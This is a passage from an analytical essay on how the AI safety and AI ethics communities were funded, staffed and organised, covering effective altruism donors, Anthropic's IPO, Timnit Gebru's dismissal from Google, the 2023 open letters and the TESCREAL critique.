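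Recruits pass through similar stages. Anyone can read LessWrong, but researchers must win the trust of existing members to join its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, and a paid job in the field is not enough. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit from the effective altruism (EA) movement, advises people on which jobs would do the most good, and shifted its focus further towards AI in 2025. Courses such as BlueDot and ARENA teach the basics. MATS, the best-known fellowship, then pairs early-career researchers with established mentors. Transformer reported in late 2025 that applications to MATS had grown about twentyfold in three years and that its admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's. A small circle of EA-aligned donors provides much of the money for MATS and ARENA.

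After training, people move between nonprofits, companies, donors and governments. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, has hired former staff of AI companies, Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. Its parent was the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later led safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Donors also pay for placements in Congress, like the fellow in Senator Heinrich's office. Jacob Metcalf, a programme director at the research institute Data & Society, estimated in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that EA and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships.

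Ahmed and colleagues studied four practices that hold the community together: forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They treat these as parts of an epistemic culture, meaning a group's shared values and accepted ways of producing knowledge. The practices support one another. A forecast that human-level AI may arrive within a decade gives students a reason to change career now, forum posts supply research problems, and prizes pay newcomers to work on them. Members then take jobs in many kinds of organisation, so their ideas reach officials through several routes.

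The study describes these practices well but cannot show how much effect they had. It has no comparison group of students who never found the forums, some of whom might have gone into AI safety anyway. It also excludes the AI ethics community by design, so it cannot establish that AI safety recruits more deliberately than other fields. Ahmed also told Hendrix that forum users sometimes advised one another not to mention a project's ties to EA. This is a more serious charge, because officials who hear the same view from several experts may not know that the experts share a donor.

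The workforce is still small. By one count, about 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022, some 300 of them on technical research and 100 on policy, advocacy and similar work. A recount in September 2025 found about 1,100, of whom 600 were technical and 500 non-technical. The count covers organisations that work on AI safety, so it misses many academics and most Chinese groups, and it rests partly on guesses about how much of an organisation's work is relevant. It also includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which are closer to AI ethics. Some of the growth may come from a more thorough search, but probably not most of it. For comparison, Anthropic alone had more than 2,500 employees by August 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

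### FTX, governments and the new AI fortunes

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, briefly became a second very large donor to the community. Between February and August 2022 the FTX Future Fund made $18.7 million in identifiable grants to AI safety, and perhaps $32 million in all. At that rate it would soon have rivalled Open Philanthropy. Some recipients were computer science professors who used the money to buy themselves out of a term's teaching, and Ahmed suspected many had not looked into the ideas behind the fund. Other people left their jobs to start organisations.

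FTX collapsed in November 2022 amid fraud. Its grants stopped, and the bankruptcy process clawed some of them back. The number of AI safety staff and organisations kept rising, although a field that depends on donations would be expected to shrink after such a loss. The most likely reason is that Open Philanthropy was still funding the field and ChatGPT was released in the same month that FTX collapsed. The scandal did more lasting harm to the reputation of effective altruism, which Bankman-Fried had publicly championed.

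Governments then became large funders. The *Genealogy* records roughly $764 million in itemised grants over the whole period, including about $309 million from five government sources. The largest of these is Britain's AI Security Institute, at $159 million, but that figure includes money for the government's own taskforce, so it is not strictly comparable with a grant to an outside group. Coefficient Giving put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025.

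The next source of money may be far larger than all of these. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). That is nearly 30 times what Coefficient Giving had distributed in total by early 2026. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts at up to three to one.

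Nobody knows how much of this will reach AI safety. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and some of the money will go to malaria nets, vaccines and animal welfare. The founders' pledge is voluntary and revocable (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and its value moves with the share price.

### What dependence does to a movement

A single dominant donor can leave a field with the donor's blind spots. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this risk in October 2025, when it published an appeal for more funders and admitted that it provided a large share of AI safety philanthropy. Critics say funding made mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, fashionable. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for it misguided and blamed Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers close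 to them.

The grants alone do not support this. The *Genealogy* found only about $1 million in itemised grants for interpretability, far less than the number of papers would suggest. But that figure excludes company salaries, and Anthropic employs many interpretability researchers. If anyone made interpretability popular, it was probably employers more than donors.

Dependence on AI companies is harder to escape than dependence on Moskovitz, because it affects what people want as well as what they can afford. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* discussed which groups Anthropic's staff were likely to support. Nonprofits that test models, do alignment research or draft workable rules looked well placed, while groups that want development to stop did not. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the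 group because the donor serves Anthropic's interests. That accusation is hard to test, since a donor might reject PauseAI because it thinks protest does not work. But the incentive exists, because a successful pause would wipe out much of the fortune that was to pay for the movement. Anthropic reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if a safety decision sent its stock to zero, so its leaders evidently worry about this incentive too.

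Some of the people who would fund AI safety watchdogs own part of the companies those watchdogs inspect. The Garland Fund, by contrast, had no stake in racial violence when it steered the NAACP away from its campaign against it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, led work on the company's 2026 safety policy, which recommends outside reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic. He has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best able to do the reviewing.

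AI safety nonprofits differ on whether to accept money from AI companies and the people who work at them. METR takes none from the companies or their executives, and says it has turned down other gifts to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, accepts money from large AI companies. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from the companies' employees. METR's rule addresses the financial conflict of interest but can't remove the social one, because evaluators and company staff often trained on the same programmes, live in the same few neighbourhoods and sometimes marry each other.

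Anthropic's staff fund efforts that would constrain their employer, including the campaigns of candidates who want AI regulation. Their money is therefore more likely to favour remedies that a company can accept than simply to silence criticism. This effect is close to the channelling that Jenkins and Eckert described.

### How far quiet influence went

For most of its history the community tried to persuade a few powerful people and avoided a wider audience, partly because its members feared that publicity about superintelligence would start a race to build it. The book *Superintelligence* did help inspire the founding of OpenAI.

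Britain's AI Security Institute, one result of the quiet approach, outlived the Conservative government that founded it and took its present name under Labour in February 2025. Another result, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

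The difference is partly that a new president can cancel an order with a signature, while an institute has staff, a budget and skills that ministers of any party may find useful. The US AI Safety Institute, set up after Biden's order, also outlived it, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Politics mattered too, since the Republicans had campaigned on repealing the order, while Labour had no quarrel with the institute. Neither government had passed a law to protect what it created, and both institutes lost the word "safety" from their names. Experts got the community into government, but it had no voters who would have objected to losing the order when power changed hands.

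It is also unclear how much of this the community caused, and readers of Matthews's essay disagreed about it. One credited EA with better-staffed government institutes and independent testing organisations, and with training programmes that would otherwise have come later or not at all. Another thought governments and companies would have acted anyway once chatbots became powerful, and noted that Australia's statements about its planned institute focused on deepfake pornography and jobs. The second reader is probably right that general interest in AI would have grown after ChatGPT anyway. It is less likely that Britain would have had dozens of people qualified to test frontier models within two years if nobody had been training them.

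The AI safety community may have contributed to the danger it hoped to prevent. Early safety advocates helped interest the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI in superhuman AI, and the researchers who left OpenAI to start Anthropic did so in the name of safety. If those companies brought dangerous AI closer, that was the community's largest effect on the world.

### The charge of insularity

Insiders make many of these criticisms too. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a project on the website of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, an interviewer asked 17 experts whether the community had made any big mistakes. According to *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, nine thought it had relied too much on theoretical arguments and eight called it too insular. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably a bad thing. Daniel Filan, one of the experts, said that if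 people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong. Three said the community was too cosy with the three AI companies, and three said it had underestimated the public and policy as routes to safety.

These numbers are minimums because the interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone. All 17 interviewees already took existential risk seriously, but they disagreed about how the community should change. Four thought that some advocates sounded too extreme, while David Krueger, a machine learning professor, thought the community was too timid about saying that AI might take over. Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, made the broadest criticism, that the community raises large sums, seeks influence in companies and governments, keeps secrets and favours its own for jobs, and that an outsider cannot easily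 tell this from an ordinary pursuit of power.

In research, insularity means that few outsiders check the work. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample is small enough that the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28 percent. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations seriously, and independent checks are also scarce in mainstream AI research. The stronger reason for concern is that government institutes now rely on alignment research.

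The usual defence is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Researchers who expect superhuman machines within a few years see little point in waiting for reviewers. Matthews's defence is that outsiders were wrong. Few computer scientists, insurers or banks shared the community's concerns in 2015, which seemed telling at the time, but these groups turned out to be poor forecasters. This is a good argument for having listened to the community about the pace of AI progress, but weaker support for its views on catastrophe or what to do about it. Matthews, who now works for Coefficient Giving, does not claim that the people at that conference were right about everything.

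The commentator Anton Leicht defends the community's distance from mass politics. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Leicht thinks the community's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy popular campaign could damage both. A campaign that took up every grievance about AI might also drop extinction, which the public ranks last among its concerns. Alex McCoy, who organises left-wing support for the advocacy group Humans First, answers that Congress will act on AI with or without the community, and that the laws will reflect the views of whoever takes part. The fate of Biden's order supports McCoy's argument, though it does not show that a popular movement would have saved the order.

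The community also lost potential allies through its insularity. Two of the 17 experts said that safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss people who study racism, sexism and the concentration of power in AI, on the grounds that extinction matters infinitely more. They compared the two communities to environmentalists who care about birds and those who care about sea levels, who have different priorities but far more in common with each other than with fossil fuel companies.

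## Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru and the AI ethics community

While donors were building the AI safety community, the AI ethics community relied mostly on the technology companies it studied. These companies employed its best-known researchers and sponsored its conferences, and their employees led many of its protests. This arrangement broke down in December 2020, when Google forced out Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team. Many researchers then looked for employers and funders outside the industry.

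### What the community had built by 2020

*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) traces the AI ethics field to an academic workshop on fairness in machine learning, first held in 2014. Its founders struggled to interest colleagues, most of whom thought that algorithms, unlike humans, weren't biased. By 2016 the workshop filled a hall at New York University, and staff of the US Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission attended. A conference now called FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) grew partly out of the workshop. The conference's sponsors in 2019 included Google, Microsoft and Twitter.

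Gebru came to AI ethics from computer vision. At the field's main conference in 2016, she counted six Black people among 8,500 attendees. She wrote afterwards that she worried more about the AI community's groupthink and arrogance than about machines taking over the world. She later co-founded Black in AI, a network for Black researchers.

In February 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, published the audit Gender Shades. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, ran them through commercial software that guesses a person's gender, and compared the errors by gender and skin tone. The software was nearly perfect on white men but misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35 percent of the time. Gebru and Buolamwini blamed training photographs scraped from the web, where men and white people are overrepresented. IBM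 and Microsoft, whose products did badly, published contrite statements. Gebru worked for Microsoft at the time. Anyone with the photographs could check the result, which gave the audit an advantage over warnings about superintelligence.

Technology workers were putting pressure on their employers. In March 2018 the public learned that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. About 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest in April. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons. In November, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. The walkout helped end forced arbitration for full-time staff.

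Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributed such victories mainly to scarce talent and a shared culture. Companies could not easily replace AI specialists who quit, and specialists who attended the same few conferences found it easier to act together. Google also depended on consumers' goodwill, unlike contractors such as Palantir, which sell to large clients. But few technology workers belonged to unions, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. Belfield doubted that the specialists' advantages would last, since universities were training more of them and a larger community might be less cohesive. The article treated people working on AI safety and AI ethics as one community, which few writers would have done three years later.

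Gebru joined Google in September 2018, after signing a letter from outside researchers against Project Maven. Her team of about a dozen people persuaded engineers to remove gendered pronouns from Gmail's suggested replies. It also helped convince Google to limit its face recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers. Its most widely copied idea was the model card, a short standard document that describes where an AI system works well and where it fails.

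### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In autumn 2020 Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a survey of the risks of large language models. The title reflects their view that the models, like parrots, repeat language without understanding it. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarised a draft. The paper argued that training the models uses a great deal of energy and benefits rich organisations, while climate change hurts poor communities most. It also argued that the training text contains racist and sexist language and is too large for anyone to audit, that the models draw effort away from research on real language understanding, and that their fluency misleads people. For example, Facebook's software once translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and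 police arrested him. The paper reported no new experiments, and many researchers who read it found it unremarkable.

In November Megan Kacholia, a Google vice president, ordered Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. Kacholia let Gebru's manager read Gebru a list of the paper's supposed faults, but not give her a copy. On 1 December Gebru offered to remove her name if Google would disclose who had reviewed the paper and how, and agree to a more open process in future. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once her team was stable. She also emailed an internal list for women in Google's AI lab, accusing the company of silencing marginalised people and urging her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity and look for ways to apply pressure from outside. Kacholia rejected the offer the next day and ended Gebru's employment at once, citing the email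 to the list.

Google says Gebru resigned. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that reviewers had been given one day's notice instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on saving energy and reducing bias. Gebru says Google fired her out of racism, sexism and a wish to censor her research. She wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. Dean had known of it since October. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* includes the full text of Dean's email and Gebru's.

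"Dismissal" describes the outcome better than "resignation" because Gebru threatened to leave only on certain conditions and at a later date. Dean's complaint about missing references is a weak explanation for the withdrawal, because authors usually deal with such complaints by revising. The draft already cited 128 works, some on the efficiency and bias research in question, and FAccT accepted the paper. It is still unclear who ordered the withdrawal or why. Some employees suspected that the paper came too close to Google's search and advertising business. One colleague described Gebru's confrontational manner as far outside the norm, and Gebru agrees that speaking out made her enemies.

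### A sudden grievance among people already organised

*Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020) reported that by mid-morning on 4 December, more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google employees, had signed a letter supporting Gebru. Eventually, 2,695 Google employees and 4,302 other people signed it. Students quoted those figures in *Stop the tech talent pipeline*, a pledge to refuse jobs at Google until it met the protesters' demands.

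After studying communities near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a 1979 accident turned many residents into activists, the sociologist Edward Walsh thought McCarthy and Zald had underrated grievances. He called such an event a suddenly imposed grievance. Gebru's dismissal fits that description, but it mostly moved people who were already sympathetic and had organised before. *Google's targeted firing of Timnit Gebru*, by alphabetworkers, notes that organisers of the 2018 walkout published the letter protesting her dismissal on the account they had used for the walkout. The Alphabet Workers Union cited the dismissal as one of its reasons for forming in January 2021, according to ZDNet's *Google fires top ethical AI expert Margaret Mitchell*, but its founders had been organising in secret for most of the previous year. The letter drew about a seventh as many Google workers as the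 walkout had, perhaps because more of them had a personal stake in how the company handled harassment, the issue behind the walkout.

The remaining members of Gebru's team asked for apologies, her return in a more senior post and Kacholia's removal from their reporting line (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020, *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for how the company had handled the departure, but Google did not bring Gebru back. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) reported that Google tied executives' pay to progress on diversity but kept the findings of its inquiry private. In February 2021 Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying that she had copied confidential documents. Mitchell had been searching her email for records of discrimination, and her lawyers said that Google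 was punishing her for raising concerns about race and gender. Google then placed its responsible AI teams under one executive and required more input from lawyers and product staff on sensitive research.

In Gamson's terms this was close to preemption, because the protesters won some of what they wanted while Google rejected its critics. The bargaining power that Belfield described was also limited, because Google needed people who could build language models more than it needed people who criticised them. A few colleagues left, including Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, who went to Apple after 14 years at Google. Outside the company, FAccT dropped Google as a sponsor, nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai, and Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI, turned down a $60,000 grant from Google. In May 2021 Google announced a larger role for language models in its search engine.

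Researchers had already been debating whether they could do honest work inside the industry, and the dispute convinced many that they could not. Engadget's *What's going on at Google AI?* reported that Alex Hanna, a member of Gebru's team, and Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who had helped lead the walkout, argued that corporate money would always come with corporate power. The researcher Deborah Raji concluded that accountability had to come from outside.

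### Foundations take over from companies

Gebru opened the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on the first anniversary of her departure from Google, to do research with marginalised communities. She has since used it as a base for her criticism of AI safety. An early project used aerial photographs to show how apartheid still shapes land use in South Africa. DAIR started with $3.7 million from donors including the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations, according to Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021). Gebru distrusted philanthropy because she thought the technology leaders who push out critics also control much of it, so DAIR planned to earn part of its income from consulting.

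The AI Now Institute, a policy research group founded in 2017, became independent in mid-2022 and now refuses corporate money. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks nonprofits, lists Microsoft Research and DeepMind among its past donors.

Grants to the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's campaign group, grew after the dispute. The Ford Foundation gave it $121,330 and $78,670 in 2020, each for about a year. The foundation then committed $1.33 million over three years in 2023, or roughly $440,000 a year, and $710,144 over two years in 2025. This fits the pattern Jenkins and Eckert described, in that the money came after the protest and went to a professional organisation. But ChatGPT was also released between the 2020 and 2023 grants, and it probably did at least as much as Gebru's dismissal to interest foundations in AI.

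AI safety groups had more to spend. The Center for AI Safety alone took in $10.2 million in 2024, according to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised less than $600,000 in grants and donations that year but ended it with net assets of $15.2 million, according to its *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025). These figures measure different things, so they give only a rough idea of the gap.

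The funding gap between AI ethics and AI safety may be narrowing. In late 2025 ten foundations promised $500 million over five years to a joint programme, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI*. That is about $100 million a year, close to what Coefficient Giving was spending on advanced AI. But the programme also covers education, the arts and security, so the ethics community will get only part of the money. The first joint grants, in 2026, included $500,000 each for DAIR, AI Now and the Council on Foreign Relations, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Some of the ten foundations also got their money from the technology industry, including the Omidyar Network, whose founder started eBay, but their fortunes depend much less on AI companies than those of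 Anthropic's staff do.

### What lasted

San Francisco became the first American city to ban police use of face recognition in May 2019, and Oakland, Boston and Portland, Oregon, soon followed. Civil liberties groups, above all the American Civil Liberties Union, led the campaigns for these bans, and audits such as Gender Shades gave them evidence. The bans came before Gebru's dismissal, so the dispute did not cause them. Such bans have held up unevenly. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020 but let its police use it again in 2022, and Virginia reversed a statewide restriction the same year. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had got around their cities' bans by asking neighbouring forces to run searches.

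During the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft halted or refused sales of face recognition to American police, according to ITPro's *Google firing Timnit Gebru is a step back for ethical AI*. Amazon first promised a one-year pause and later extended it indefinitely. Microsoft said it would wait for a national law, which Congress has not passed. Police could still buy from specialist firms such as Clearview AI, so the promises mostly changed who sold the technology. Google's concessions were less durable. In February 2025 it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and in the same week it abandoned its diversity hiring targets.

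The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the community's largest legal gain. It is based partly on ethics guidelines that a group of 52 experts wrote for the European Commission. Belfield reported that Commissioner Margrethe Vestager had indicated that future regulation would build on the group's work. Since February 2025 the Act has banned several practices that ethics advocates had campaigned against, including social scoring, indiscriminately collecting face images from the internet to build databases, and most emotion recognition at work and in schools. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, although ethics and digital rights groups had wanted a complete ban.

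The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. They include the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that groups like AlgorithmWatch had demanded. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these rules, in most cases until December 2027, but its proposal left the prohibitions in force.

In 2025 the US federal government turned against rules on bias. In April President Trump ordered agencies to play down "disparate impact", the legal doctrine that a practice can be discriminatory because of its results, whatever its intent. Audits like Gender Shades measure results, so the order made them less useful in federal enforcement. A July order barred agencies from buying language models that promote ideas about diversity, equity and inclusion. In a December order against state AI laws, Trump criticised Colorado's 2024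 law against algorithmic discrimination by name. Colorado's legislators had already postponed that law once.

The most durable gain may be that leading AI companies now publish documents derived from Mitchell and Gebru's model cards with their major releases, often under the name "system cards". The companies still choose most of what goes into them, but the practice has continued since both women's jobs at Google ended.

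### Why the community had no election money

Gage found that the AI ethics community had influence in 2026 but spent nothing on the elections. Part of the reason is legal. AI Now is a 501(c)(3) charity, which may not support or oppose candidates, and private foundations may not pay for election campaigns either. AI safety charities face the same ban, but their community also includes Anthropic and wealthy individuals, who can give to other kinds of organisation. Ethics groups that refuse company money on principle have no equivalent donor. Their most likely wealthy allies are trade unions. The American Federation of Teachers and a professors' association helped to fund Guardrails Alliance, one of the AI Populist super PACs. The view that AI's main problem is who controls it therefore had financial backing, though not from the ethics community.

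The lack of money probably did the community little harm before 2025. It had won its main gains from city councils, European officials and companies worried about their reputations, and no plausible sum from its donors would have changed the presidential election that led to the federal reversals. The lack of money may matter more from now on, because Congress is considering whether to override state laws, including those on bias, and the findings of Amenta and colleagues suggest that electoral pressure will count for more there than protest. AI Now's recent work includes testimony to New York's city council in October 2026 and a statement to Congress on a pending bill in November. Its opponents can make similar arguments and also threaten to spend money to defeat members of Congress who vote against them.

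## The open letters of 2023 and the quarrel between safety and ethics

In 2020 Belfield described AI safety and AI ethics specialists as a single community. The two groups already had different employers, donors and meeting places, but few outsiders had a reason to notice. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, journalists and politicians asked what was dangerous about AI, and the two groups gave different answers. Two public appeals in the spring of 2023 turned that difference into an open quarrel.

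### The pause letter and the reply to it

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to prevent large-scale harm from powerful technologies, published the first open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on 28 March 2023. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

The institute said labs were racing to build "digital minds" that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It blamed the competition rather than any particular company, which made the letter easier to sign. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs refused, and it wanted independent experts and the labs to use the time to write safety protocols together. For the longer term, it called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters,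 watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

The institute appealed to urgency, duty and some hope of success as reasons to act. OpenAI had recently written that labs might at some point need to limit the growth of their computing power, and the institute replied that the point had come. It argued that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions for everyone. It also noted that society had held back from human cloning and other risky technologies, an example that guarded against the loss of hope Benford had found among disarmament activists.

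By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI. Some early signatures were fake. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said people had maliciously added names before the launch, and that the real signatories did not agree with it on everything. None of the leading labs paused. Musk's involvement also hurt the campaign's credibility, because the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, and he soon founded an AI company, xAI.

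The institute had tried to draw on the ethics community's work. The first source in the letter's first footnote was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper at the centre of Gebru's dismissal from Google. Three days after the launch, Gebru and three of her co-authors on the paper rejected the letter. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) argued that the harm comes from the people and corporations that deploy AI. The harms they named were worker exploitation, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wrote that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the software can do and shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine.

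They called for regulation that enforces transparency. Companies would have to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products generate. People already affected by AI, such as gig workers, artists and migrants at automated borders, would have a say. They argued that companies had chosen the race for profit and that laws could change it. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

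The two texts overlap more than their tone suggests. The institute and Gebru and colleagues both favored watermarking and objected to leaving decisions to technology executives. Gebru and colleagues were wrong that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, because the institute had raised propaganda and job losses and asked for liability. Their dismissal of human-competitive AI as hype is also less convincing now that AI systems have advanced very quickly. But their point about responsibility still holds, because a company should answer for a capable system at least as much as for a poor one. Mitchell also pointed out that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", which was a practical weakness in the proposed pause.

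### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs, published a much shorter appeal, the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it at the launch (Goudarzi, 2023), including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter.

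As a frame, the sentence is almost entirely motivational. It identifies a danger but blames nobody for it, and it proposes no remedy beyond giving the danger priority. Its reason to act is the danger's severity, which it conveys by comparison with threats that governments already take seriously. Because it assigned no blame and proposed no specific remedy, the chief executives could sign without committing themselves to anything. Marian Croak, whom Google had put in charge of its responsible AI teams after dismissing Gebru, also signed.

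The center kept the statement short to make it easier for experts to voice fears about the worst risks and to see how many others shared them. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the appeal, expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the "overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss without looking foolish. The appeal did well by that standard. The question of extinction reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament in 2023, and Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety that November. But the appeal gave officials no policy to adopt, and anyone could support it while opposing a particular law.

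### The charge of distraction

Ethics researchers objected that talk of extinction draws attention, money and legislative effort away from people AI is hurting now. Müller and Spielkamp argue that such talk also suits AI companies. A *Nature* editorial made a version of the charge in June 2023, urging people to stop talking about a future doomsday while AI poses risks today.

Some advocates of AI safety answered by ranking the dangers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that other issues would "cease to even matter" once everyone was extinct. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who was asked about the risks Gebru had written about and said that machines replacing humans as the most intelligent beings was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. These answers tended to confirm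 the charge, since they implied that present harms should wait.

Hendrycks gave a better answer in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). He argued that governments and companies should deal with misinformation and malicious use and also prepare for extinction risks, as they should have prepared for pandemics before COVID-19. Societies do work on several problems at once. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) notes that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered civil rights and jobs as well as biological weapons. At the British summit a few days after the order, Vice President Kamala Harris widened the meaning of the word "existential". She described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake pictures, and asked, "is that not existential for her?"

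Müller and Spielkamp doubt that the two concerns can coexist so easily. They accept that work on present and future risks could be complementary, but they object to how longtermists set priorities. Multiplying even a 1 percent chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people makes it outweigh any harm to people alive today. They add that the probabilities are expert guesses, not observed frequencies. They also think longtermists give too little weight to slower routes to disaster, such as human rights violations that could erode democracy and leave societies unable to cooperate against any large threat.

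This is a strong objection to longtermism, but people can worry about extinction without being longtermists. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of outcomes such as human extinction from human-level AI at 5 percent. A 5 percent chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive, without counting future generations. At one in a million, the figure falls to 8,000, and discrimination or deepfakes might well deserve more attention. Most of the quarrel is therefore about how likely catastrophe is, and a critic who thinks it practically impossible is right, on that assumption, to call the subject a distraction. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to the *Nature* editorial, defends the principle that the worse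 an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Müller and Spielkamp would still object to the arithmetic, because they think some rights should never be traded against expected benefits.

Safety researchers and engineers also complain that the ethics field's demands for justice or inclusion, even if right, are too vague for an engineer to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller, whose study of the two fields is described below, call this the scoping argument.

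### The TESCREAL critique

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published an argument that went beyond priorities to the origins of the AI safety movement. They grouped seven overlapping schools of thought under the acronym TESCREAL:

- transhumanism, the aim of enhancing human beings through technology;
- Extropianism, an optimistic libertarian form of transhumanism that began in the late 1980s;
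- singularitarianism, the expectation that smarter-than-human machines will transform the world;
- cosmism, a vision of spreading intelligence through the universe;
- Rationalism, the movement around Yudkowsky and LessWrong;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism.

Gebru and Torres trace these schools to the eugenics of the early twentieth century, whose followers ranked people by supposed intelligence and wanted to breed a better population. In Silva and Oduro's summary, the schools inherited eugenic ideas about IQ, and most of their adherents dream of a superintelligence more rational than any human. The dream is both utopian and apocalyptic, because a technology powerful enough to create paradise could also destroy humanity. Gebru and Torres argue that fear of the apocalypse makes believers want to build the technology first.

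The last claim is well supported, since safety advocates played a part in the origins of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The acronym also explains why the seemingly opposed accelerationists and safety advocates often share a vocabulary and a picture of the future.

The link to eugenics is weaker as an argument against AI safety. An idea's origins can explain its blind spots, but they cannot show that it is false. Hinton and Bengio came to their fears through their own research on neural networks, not through Extropianism. Followers of the seven schools also disagree about what to do, since some want superintelligence as soon as possible and others want a ban. The critique is most useful on the narrower question of whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. Silva and Oduro, whose study concerns harm to Black people, found that most AI companies' published safety frameworks have no threshold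 that would trigger action against discrimination, however widespread. Such thresholds do exist for biological weapons and loss of control.

### Who writes papers with whom

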